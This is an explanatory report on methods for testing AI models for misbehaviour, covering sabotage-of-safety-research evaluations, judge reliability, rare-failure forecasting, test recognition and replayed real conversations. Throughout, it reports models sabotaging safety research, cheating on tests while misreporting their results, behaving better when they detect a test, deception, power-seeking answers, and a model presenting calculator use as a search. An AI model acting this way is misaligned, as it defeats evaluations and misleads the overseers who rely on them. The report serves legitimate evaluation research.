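The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses simulated scenarios to check whether models sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. In a round with newer models, UK AISI tested whether they would continue sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advises caution about these results because the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour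 and models increasingly recognise them as tests.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known faults by giving a model hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, then comparing its scores with those of the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. These results are good evidence that Bloom detects behaviour that appears readily. They provide little evidence about rare behaviour, because a model with such instructions misbehaves often.

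### How far to trust the judge

The judge is the oracle in these tests, so its mistakes can't be distinguished from real results. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 conversations, the margin of error around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

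Rank correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too strict. If the judge scored every conversation one point too high, the ranking would stay the same, but more conversations would reach 7 and the reported rate would rise. Gupta and colleagues also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1's scores agreed with human scores most reliably in the low and high categories. The few large disagreements mostly involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

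Some judges also give the same conversation different scores. When the researchers had each judge score the same conversations five times, the Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied a good deal. Using judges from several companies, as Petri 2.0 does, reduces the effect of one model's peculiarities, but by less than it appears to, because language models share many errors.

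A person who reads quickly can also make mistakes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes tests that give a model an easy opportunity to cheat. After skimming some conversations in which the grader had reported cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice suspected that the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its solution sounded innocent. But the grader was right, since the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

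### How much the scenarios vary

A hundred generated conversations may amount to far fewer separate tests if many are variations of the same scenario. Bloom's diversity setting controls the share of distinct scenarios. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. If the altered versions always gave the same result as the original, the 50 tests would provide no more information than the ten originals.

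Gupta and colleagues tested how accurate this is by running each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios produced the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating them added little information. For those in between, a small difference in the conversation could change the result. Altered versions of a scenario followed the same pattern. Testers who want to know how widespread a behaviour is should therefore use most of their budget for new scenarios.

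The choice of generator also shapes the tests. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. For "increasing pep", one of the ten odd behaviours, the instructed model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when the other models did. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models hardly differed in this behaviour.

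### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Even a varied set of tests is too small to show behaviour that appears once in millions of prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast such behaviour from each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer, which ordinary tests discard. Two prompts may both get a safe answer in a test, although one gets a bad answer in one run out of a hundred and the other in one out of a billion. They call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability, p. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so their method forecasts the highest p in the deployment.

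1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts in use.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, by running it many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular bad answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
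5. Extend the line to a larger n. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The paper's last formula has log n − b, but it should be log n + b, as step 4 shows.

If p is written as 10⁻ᵏ, a straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by the same fraction. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, k falls by a third with each tenfold increase.

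| One prompt in | k | Chance of a bad answer is at least | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no bad answers, but a set of a million prompts is forecast to include one that produces a bad answer about once in fifteen tries.

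Many weak prompts can add up to the same danger as one strong prompt. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each runs once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

For 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 tries, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of those prompts, and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rate rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

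The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, where even a large factor has little practical effect. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead was worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also gave forecasts that were too low, the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

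Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched the full answers for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would fail more than half the time. They also forecast which instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. The average error for these forecasts was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

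The method fails if the prompts in use differ from those in the test. People trying to misuse a model change their prompts when the first ones don't work, and Jones and colleagues did not study this. The method can also fail if the sample is too small to show the true shape of the tail. Even if the line fits well, the method will miss a failure mode unrelated to any of the sampled prompts, such as bad behaviour in a language that none of them uses.

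Sampling error is a smaller problem, but it grows the further the forecast extrapolates. If the one-in-1,000 value in the example were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a factor of three lower, the forecast for a million prompts would fall by a factor of five, from 6.5% to 1.3%. The method also needs some bad answers to measure. When fewer than ten prompts had produced any in 100 runs, Jones and colleagues had to increase the number of runs to 500.

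The researchers checked forecasts of single prompts only up to 90,000 prompts, and forecasts of the combined risk up to 500,000. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has checked whether it does, and a slight bend in the line would cause much larger errors at that distance.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect clues that a situation is artificial, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a secret file left in an obvious place, and then behave differently. This problem doesn't arise with a digit classifier, which gives the same answer for an image whether a tester or a customer submits it.

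Models are getting better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK AISI results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. A separate set of notes, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic attributes most of that increase to more refusals and to the way the model phrases them.

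Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative, come from a few days' work, and cover a single test environment.

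An Anthropic system card, quoted on the forum page *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a more direct experiment. Researchers suppressed a pattern in a model's activations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The model then less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more, while suppressing random patterns had much less effect. This suggests that an ordinary audit had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

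Tests can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI, on long tasks where an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) similarly reports that deception by Claude Opus 4.1 fell by 29% when test prompts were rewritten to look more like real use.

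Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the situation was a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a false one lowered it. An agent that treats a test as one of persistence, for example, might work around a restriction it would follow in ordinary work. This finding is compatible with peralice's, because the added line said both that the situation was a test and that the test measured behaviour.

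The direction of the error therefore depends on the model and the scenario, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming real behaviour is always worse.

One remedy is to make the scenarios more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a separate model checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten before they reach the tested model. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the older instructions. On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no firm evidence on how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

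As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, this was because some models never noticed the opportunity to misbehave, which the realistic versions introduced later and buried in routine material. A lower score in such a test can therefore mean that the model missed the opportunity rather than chose not to take it.

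### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can avoid most artificial clues by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because they sampled the conversations at random from real use, the share of bad replies directly estimates the failure rate, without importance weights.

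They also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised the replayed conversations as tests. The table compares the replayed conversations with real use and three sets of conventional tests. The second and third columns come from the model's written reasoning.

| Source | Called a test when asked | Mentions a test of its alignment | Discusses how it is being overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
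| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the grading | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column needs careful interpretation because Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions. But real and replayed conversations match on all three measures.

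In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a type of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. OpenAI's existing test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The typical estimate from the replayed conversations was still wrong by a factor of 1.5.

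However, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for only one model, GPT-5.4, and for that model the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The same grading model scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison can't reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the grader consistently overlooks.

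The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test system and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

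Replaying a session is harder when the model uses tools. An agent's work may involve hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, then asked a third model to tell real and simulated sessions apart. At first, the simulation passed for the real session in 11.6% of comparisons. They then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the rate rose to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable.

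Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. When the method used WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. It picked the better of two models 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but weak support for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Replayed conversations also share the main weakness of a random test set, which is that they can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour could still occur thousands of times per billion messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists replayed conversations alongside fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits, which deliberately search for failures.
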